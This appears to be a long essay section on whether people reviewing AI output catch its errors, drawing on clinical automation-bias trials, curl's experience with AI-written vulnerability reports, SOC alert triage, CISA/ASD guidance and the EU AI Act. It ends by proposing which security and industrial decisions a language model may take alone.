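Seeing a model's reasons may help a reviewer spot its mistakes, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared several ways of presenting GPT-4's advice to 101 radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases, each from a short description and one or more scans.

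Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without AI. A diagnosis with little or no explanation improved accuracy by 5.0 points, and a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, improved it by 2.5. Neither of the smaller gains was statistically significant.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures on wrong advice only weakly support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain answer. With the list of diagnoses, they followed the model's wrong first choice in 80.0% of cases. The list was meant to encourage doctors to consider alternatives, but it may have looked as if the model had already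 compared them carefully.

Part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may come from more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave a plain answer. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage after a statistical adjustment for the accuracy of the advice, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases where all formats were right or all were wrong. That last comparison is inconclusive because it also excludes the cases where the format had the most room to make a difference.

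Citations raise a similar problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with a language model's answer and the passages it cited. The physicians judged whether each passage supported the model's answer before deciding whether to change their own.

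The model's advice improved physicians' average accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. It led them to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 correct ones. The table shows how their judgment of the citations related to these changes.

| Physician's judgment of the citations | Adopted correct advice when initially wrong | Kept a correct answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the advice | 77% (93 of 121) | 35% (8 of 23) |
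| None supported the advice | 34% (17 of 50) | 92% (23 of 25) |

Physicians rejected wrong advice almost every time they found the citations unconvincing. When a citation seemed to support the wrong advice, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof even if it lacks the evidence the answer needs.

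These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't experimentally vary citation quality. A physician who already found the wrong answer plausible may have judged its citations more generously, so the citations may not have caused all of the deference. Still, a real but irrelevant log line that passes a software citation check could persuade an analyst in the same way.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when the advice came with visual explanations.

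### Reviewers with too much to read

All of these experiments gave reviewers a manageable number of cases, but security analysts often have far more. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed and interviewed SOC staff, who described having to check large numbers of false alarms by hand. Many were "benign triggers", alarms that correctly matched a rule but had a legitimate explanation. For example, an administrator's maintenance script may behave much like an intruder. Recognising a benign trigger takes knowledge of the organisation, so an analyst can't dismiss it just by confirming that the event happened.

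More recent figures suggest the volume remains high. Bono reports that employees of a large company may submit hundreds or thousands of suspicious emails a week, most of them harmless. At the control group's pace, 1,000 emails would take one analyst about 38 hours.

The best public record of how AI-written reports affect reviewers comes from curl, an open-source program that transfers data over the internet and has many billions of installations. Anyone can report a security flaw in curl, and a small team decides whether the flaw is real. The team's task is much like that of an analyst checking a model's flags, although the reports concern source code rather than live monitoring data. The record covers only false alarms, because nobody knows which flaws the reports missed.

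The curl team received many invented vulnerability reports during 2025. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of that year's submissions were "AI slop" and that only about 5% had identified genuine vulnerabilities. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a report in which the faulty function did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the report's author or AI tool had made up the debugging session and the contents of the processor's registers.

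The reviewers could recognise such inventions, but it took time. At that stage, the team had seven experienced maintainers and received three or four reports a week. Stenberg (2025) writes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that assessing a report could take from hours to several days and usually involved several people.

Attempts to discourage the reports had little success. The technology news site LWN reports that Stenberg added a form asking people to declare their use of AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming only partly worked. In early 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports.

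### Fewer inventions, more work

Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, wrote in October that the invented reports had been "practically gone" since the spring, although all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) had put the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15–16%, slightly higher than in 2024.

Ending the payments may have helped, but better models probably mattered more. Stenberg asked other open-source projects, and people from more than 20 of them, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they had seen the same trend. These projects are unlikely to have all changed their reward policies at the same time.

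Better reports didn't reduce the workload. By May 2026, the team was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024, according to *The pressure* (2026). In one week in October it received about ten a day, and Stenberg wrote in his weekly update of October 24 that he had spent most of the week sorting them. Accurate reports also take longer to assess than obvious inventions, because the maintainers have to work out whether a real defect could harm anyone.

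A set of 45 reports from November 2026 shows what the remaining errors look like. They came from OSS-Scanner, a service by the AI company Anthropic that searches open-source software for vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

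Forty-one of the 45 reports described a real problem, but only 5 described a vulnerability. The typical error was therefore to infer a security risk from a real but minor bug. The confirmation rate was low partly because the team applied a stricter standard to minor vulnerabilities.

The completely wrong report recommended replacing correct code in curl with a version that had the vulnerability the report warned about. A tired reviewer who accepted the patch would have introduced that vulnerability.

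This changes reviewers' work from checking whether the evidence exists to judging what it means. Stenberg notes that many AI-written reports describe combinations of settings that real users are unlikely to try. Like a benign trigger in a SOC, such a report can be fully accurate and still not need urgent attention.

### Changes to the review process

A warning light based on other models' ratings has the best experimental support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. Each rating was the average of scores from three models from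 different families.

Physicians with these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested the general statement and the traffic light together, so it can't show which one helped. Microsoft's analysts also received accuracy figures and still missed nearly half of the attacks the model had wrongly dismissed, so the traffic light's case-by-case warning is the more likely cause of the improvement.

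The benefit may be smaller for a model's natural errors. The researchers inserted the mistakes themselves, so the other three models had no particular reason to share them. Models often share natural errors, as Augustin and colleagues found with photographs, and the light could then turn green for a wrong answer.

Step-by-step explanations improved radiologists' overall accuracy but have not clearly made wrong advice easier to reject. The evidence for training as a safeguard is weaker. The physicians in Pakistan lost accuracy despite their 20-hour course, but the trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether they would have lost more without the course.

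A common proposal is to ask reviewers to decide before they see the model's verdict. The Microsoft figures suggest this could catch more attacks but also raise many more false alarms. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but this doesn't show that either is better than the other at catching the AI's errors.

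Chanda and colleagues propose three changes that nobody has yet tested in their setting:

- warn the reviewer when the search for evidence produced weak results
- show whether a source proves the answer or merely covers the same subject
- require an explicit check before the reviewer changes an answer.

The first would suit alert triage particularly well, because GPT-4.1 often dismissed attacks in ALERT-BENCH after its searches found nothing. An analyst who saw "no records found" beside the model's verdict might try another search.

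Evidence that reviewers can test for themselves may also help. Stenberg is glad that AI-written reports now often include working code that triggers the problem, which used to be a hard part of writing a report. In a SOC, the equivalent would be a saved search that retrieves the cited records.

To cope with the volume, curl has since October 26, 2026 required people to submit reports of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them. Over 90% of earlier submissions fell below high severity. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, expects the change to spread the work among more people without reducing the work per report, and accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit minor flaws. Most SOCs could not do the same, because their alerts contain private information about the organisation and its staff.

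## Should a language model make the final decision in a critical setting?

On present evidence, a language model shouldn't make the final decision to dismiss a serious alert or take an irreversible action. But requiring a person to approve every decision isn't a reliable safeguard, because reviewers miss many of a model's errors. A more promising approach is to let the model act alone where mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice, and to restrict it elsewhere.

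### The argument for keeping the model as an assistant

The usual argument has four stated premises and a fifth that often goes unstated:

1. A language model's errors are hard to predict.
2. Its confidence is an unreliable guide to which of its answers are wrong.
3. Some wrong decisions cause harm that nobody can undo.
4. Someone must answer for the decision, and a model can't.
5. A person who makes the final decision will correct enough of the model's errors, and soon enough.

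If all five hold, the model should advise and a person should decide.

Individual errors are hard to predict in both language models and human analysts. Engineers rely on many parts whose individual failures they can't predict, as long as they know the failure rate. But a language model's miss rate is hard to learn when anomalies are rare, and it may change after a software upgrade. A model may also misjudge the same kind of attack on every shift and for every customer who uses it, whereas analysts on different shifts have different blind spots.

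Khanmohammadi and colleagues' tests showed that the model's confidence is an unreliable guide, which is a reason not to let it determine what the model may do. Limits could still be based on something else, such as the type of machine or a measured error rate.

Waiting can cause irreversible harm, as can acting. Undoing a decision also depends on someone noticing the mistake in time. An analyst could reopen a dismissed alert with one click but has no reason to, so a dismissal can be as final as deleting a file. By contrast, if the model wrongly locks an employee out of an account, the employee will probably call the help desk within minutes.

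Someone must be accountable for the decision, but that person doesn't have to approve each case. Engineers are accountable for automatic shutdown systems that act faster than a person could, because the engineers chose the limits, tested them and can change them. Someone could be accountable for a language model in the same way, but only if they had a good estimate of how often it fails.

The argument for human review assumes, without saying so, that reviewers will catch the model's errors. This is its weakest premise, since analysts in the Microsoft trial accepted nearly half of the agent's false dismissals. The argument therefore works best for decisions whose errors stay hidden or do permanent damage, and it works only if the reviewer has the time and evidence to disagree.

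### What the infrastructure agencies advise

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Seven other agencies contributed, including the FBI and the British, Canadian and German cyber security authorities. Operational technology means the systems that control physical equipment, such as dams, water treatment works and traffic signals.

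The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. Their main reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can hallucinate, which would give operators false information. This could lead to unsafe operating conditions, damaged equipment and halted production. CISA and ASD's ACSC also warn that AI decisions can be hard to audit, that AI may respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing, and that tighter links between automated actions make it easier for one failure to cause others.

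"Safety" here means protecting people and property from physical harm, so the warning doesn't cover a model that triages alerts on an office network. But closing an alarm about rising pressure in a boiler is in effect a safety decision, even if it is labeled triage, because people may stay near the boiler as a result.

The agencies use the Purdue model, which arranges an industrial site's systems in levels, to describe where different kinds of AI usually run. Predictive models are typically used at Levels 0 to 3, which range from sensors and local controllers to site-wide monitoring, for example to detect early signs of equipment trouble. Language models typically run on the business networks at Levels 4 and 5, sometimes using data exported from the plant.

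This split describes common practice and isn't a ban, but it fits the agencies' advice on network design. They prefer the plant to send data out without giving the AI system a permanent connection back in. An engineer could then still be misled by a hallucination, but the system on the business network couldn't directly open a valve.

CISA and ASD's ACSC also warn that alarm errors distract operators, who may then make mistakes, and can cause needless shutdowns or safety incidents. They add that operators who depend on AI can overlook critical information that it has missed and lose the skills to run equipment manually. Human review may therefore become a weaker safeguard the longer the AI appears to work well.

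To reduce these risks, the agencies recommend that sites:

- train staff to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses
- compare the number of false positives with the base rate of real events
- limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved
- return to conventional automation or manual control if performance falls below a set threshold.

The guidance is advisory, and the agencies base their warning on general reasoning about reliability rather than measured error rates. But the poor results with many sensors in Liu, Luo and colleagues' spacecraft tests are consistent with the warning.

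### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union has a binding rule on human oversight, but it doesn't yet apply to detection systems and will cover fewer of them than one might expect. Article 14 of the AI Act concerns "high-risk" systems. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, usually the developer, must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able, as appropriate, to:

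- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to intervene, but it doesn't generally require them to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although some police and border uses may be exempt. This check applies only to matches, so it doesn't cover cases where the system fails to recognise someone.

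Awareness of automation bias is also a modest requirement. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can warn analysts about automation bias, but the warning won't help much if their employer gives them 30 seconds per alert.

Critical infrastructure is one of the Act's high-risk areas, but only "safety components" count. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives draft examples:

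| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns | Yes |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check | No |
| Warns a grid control centre of likely outages, as one precaution among several | No |
| Monitors water pressure | Yes |
| Controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Yes |
| Monitors a grid's communication networks for cyberattacks | No |

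The two systems that detect anomalies in grid data are hard to tell apart, since both inform a human decision. The Commission treats one as lower risk because an operator checks its output, so human review helps to exempt a system from the rule meant to make that review effective.

The reasoning about outage warnings is also incomplete. The Commission notes that a wrong warning wouldn't itself cause an outage. But an operator who relies on the system might do nothing when it misses a real fault.

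The Act itself may be stricter than these examples. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended it in July 2026, counts a component as a safety component if its failure endangers people's health and safety, even if its purpose is only to assist users. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

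Alert triage in a SOC will usually fall outside Article 14. According to *Recital 55*, as ai-act-law.eu reproduces it, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components.

As the National Law Review explains, the 2026 amendment also moved the start date for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards that providers need to comply were delayed. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, confirms the new date and gives 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

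Medical devices fall under the later date. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* sets two conditions: the AI must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product must need a third-party assessment. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the Medical Devices Regulation among the laws whose products can meet these conditions.

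Since the AI can itself be the product, a program that flags abnormal heart rhythms could be high-risk even if it only advises a doctor, while a grid detector that only advises an operator might not be high-risk. The amended Act also allows the Commission to limit Article 14 for products already covered by laws that provide equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies.

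### The case for letting the model decide

Supporters of automation point out that many alerts get no human review. In a survey reported in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026), 55% of alerts went uninvestigated and only 2% of organisations fully investigated every alert. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that alerts related to companies' use of AI rose 685% from February to June 2026, and that 94.1% of them were noise.

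The two sets of figures come from Dropzone AI and Intezer, which sell AI for this work and so have a commercial interest in emphasising the shortage of analysts. However, SOC staff have described similar problems in independent research.

Suppose a team reads 45% of its alerts and recognises 80% of the attacks among them. If attacks are equally common in the unread alerts, the team catches 36% of the attacks that raised an alert. A model that reads every alert and wrongly dismisses 40% of attacks would catch 60%. Real teams probably do better than 36% because they read the most serious alerts first. Still, a model that is less accurate than a careful analyst could catch more attacks than an overloaded SOC.

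The team can use both the model and the analysts. If the model read only the alerts that analysts would have ignored, and analysts confirmed every attack it escalated, together they would catch 69% of attacks. The model's dismissals would do little harm, since nobody would have read those alerts otherwise.

Luo, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *ALPHA*, go further and propose "human-free" anomaly detection in logs. Their system works as follows:

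1. Software sorts log messages into 15 groups of similar messages.
2. GPT-4o labels the five most typical messages in each group as normal or anomalous.
3. Software gives the majority label to the whole group.
4. A conventional classifier learns from these labels and then judges new logs.

The classifiers achieved F1 scores of 95–99%, almost the same as with human labels. This is good evidence that a language model can save people a great deal of labelling. However, GPT-4o doesn't make the final decision in this system, and when it labelled logs directly in an early test, its accuracy was only 71–75%. People also had to label a small set of logs at the start to help choose the examples in the prompt.

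About 22% of the logs in one test set and 40% in the other were anomalies, far more than most live systems produce. On the 22% set, the better classifier's F1 was 99.19%. If its precision and recall were equal, it raised about 9 false alarms on 3,910 normal logs. At that rate, 100,000 events with 10 anomalies would produce about 226 false alarms, and someone would have to check them. A rare anomaly might also be grouped with many normal messages and receive the wrong label.

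Elastic, which sells security software, offers a commercial version of the idea. In SiliconANGLE's *Alert Zero and the AI-powered SOC* (2026), Mike Nichols, who runs Elastic's security business, says skilled analysts now spend their days on minor work. He describes a queue that shows them only validated attacks. Before confirming an attack, Elastic's software searches raw events, checks risk scores and compares several data sources.

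Under this proposal, people would help judge confirmed attacks but would not review what the software leaves out, so a buyer would need to know how many real attacks never reach human reviewers. In *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, Vuksan (2026) uses the 2023 breach of 3CX, a maker of phone software, to argue that AI agents should have stronger evidence before they close alerts. The intruders hid malicious code in 3CX's genuine software, so an alert about it could easily look like a false alarm.

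Waiting for a person can also be costly. Let p be the probability that an alert is a real attack, h the harm per minute of delay, T the number of minutes until a person decides, and c the cost of acting on a false alarm. If acting stops the attack, acting immediately is better when

p·h·T > (1 − p)·c

In a hypothetical example, an attack causes $100 of harm a minute and an analyst needs 20 minutes to review an alert. If ending a user's session by mistake costs $50, the system should act without waiting for the analyst whenever the probability of a real attack is above 2.4%. If stopping a production line by mistake costs $100,000, that probability must be above 98%.

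An overconfident model is therefore much more dangerous when it controls the production line. If it reports a 99% probability of an anomaly when the true probability is 80%, stopping the line on average prevents $1,600 in harm but costs $20,000.

A final objection is that review can shift blame without adding safety. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes an expert who complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea". An analyst who must approve 400 verdicts in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each. If an attack gets through, the employer can blame the analyst for it, despite having left too little time to investigate. This is a strong objection to token review, and an employer who can't offer proper review should openly take responsibility for the automated decision.

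### Authority by type of action

These arguments are compatible with a middle position in which the model's authority depends on the action:

| Action | Who decides | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | The model, with read-only access | It omits an important record |
| Ranking alerts | The model | Nobody reads the bottom of the queue |
| Escalating an alert | The model | False alarms overwhelm the analysts |
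| Taking a brief, reversible action | The model, within limits that people set | Repeated disruption |
| Dismissing an alert | A fixed rule or a person | The rule is too loose, or the person copies the model |
| Taking an irreversible action | A person, or a conventional safety system if seconds matter | Delay or mistaken approval |

The model has more freedom to escalate than to dismiss because a person sees the reasoning behind an escalation and can reject it. A fixed rule is one that ordinary software can apply without relying on the model's opinion, such as Canale's limit on the risk score of alerts that the model may close. In a busy SOC, such rules would have to handle most dismissals, or the work would return to the analysts.

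Ranking needs a safeguard too, because analysts may never reach the lowest-ranked alerts. The team could reserve part of each shift to review a random sample from the bottom of the queue.

Whether an action is reversible also depends on the setting. Restarting an office laptop is a minor nuisance, but restarting a controller in a chemical plant could be dangerous.

### An industrial alarm and a security alert

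Suppose vibration in a power station's generator passes its alarm limit. A conventional protection system will stop the generator if the vibration reaches a second, higher limit, and the language model can't change that system. The model works on the business network with exported data. It gathers recent vibration readings, bearing temperatures and maintenance records, puts the alarm at the top of the queue and alerts an engineer. It isn't allowed to silence the alarm, change the limits or declare the sensor faulty.

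Suppose the model invents a maintenance note about false readings from the sensor. The alarm stays open, and the engineer can measure the vibration with a handheld instrument. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend this kind of independent check. If the vibration is high, the engineer can reduce the load or stop the generator. The invented note could still cause a delay if the engineer believed it, so the site should require the measurement before anyone closes the alarm.

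Suppose a SOC receives an alert that an employee's account has signed in from a new country at 02:10 and opened a folder of customer contracts. The model gathers the account's login history and escalates the alert. It can also end the session immediately, since a genuine employee can prove their identity and sign in again.

The model then finds a conference abroad in the employee's calendar. It can report this as a possible explanation but can't close the alert, because an intruder who controls the account could have written the entry. A fixed rule might allow the alert to be closed if ordinary software finds the trip in a booking system that the account can't edit and confirms that the sign-in came from the employee's company laptop. Otherwise an analyst decides whether to close it. Only an analyst can delete the account or wipe the laptop.
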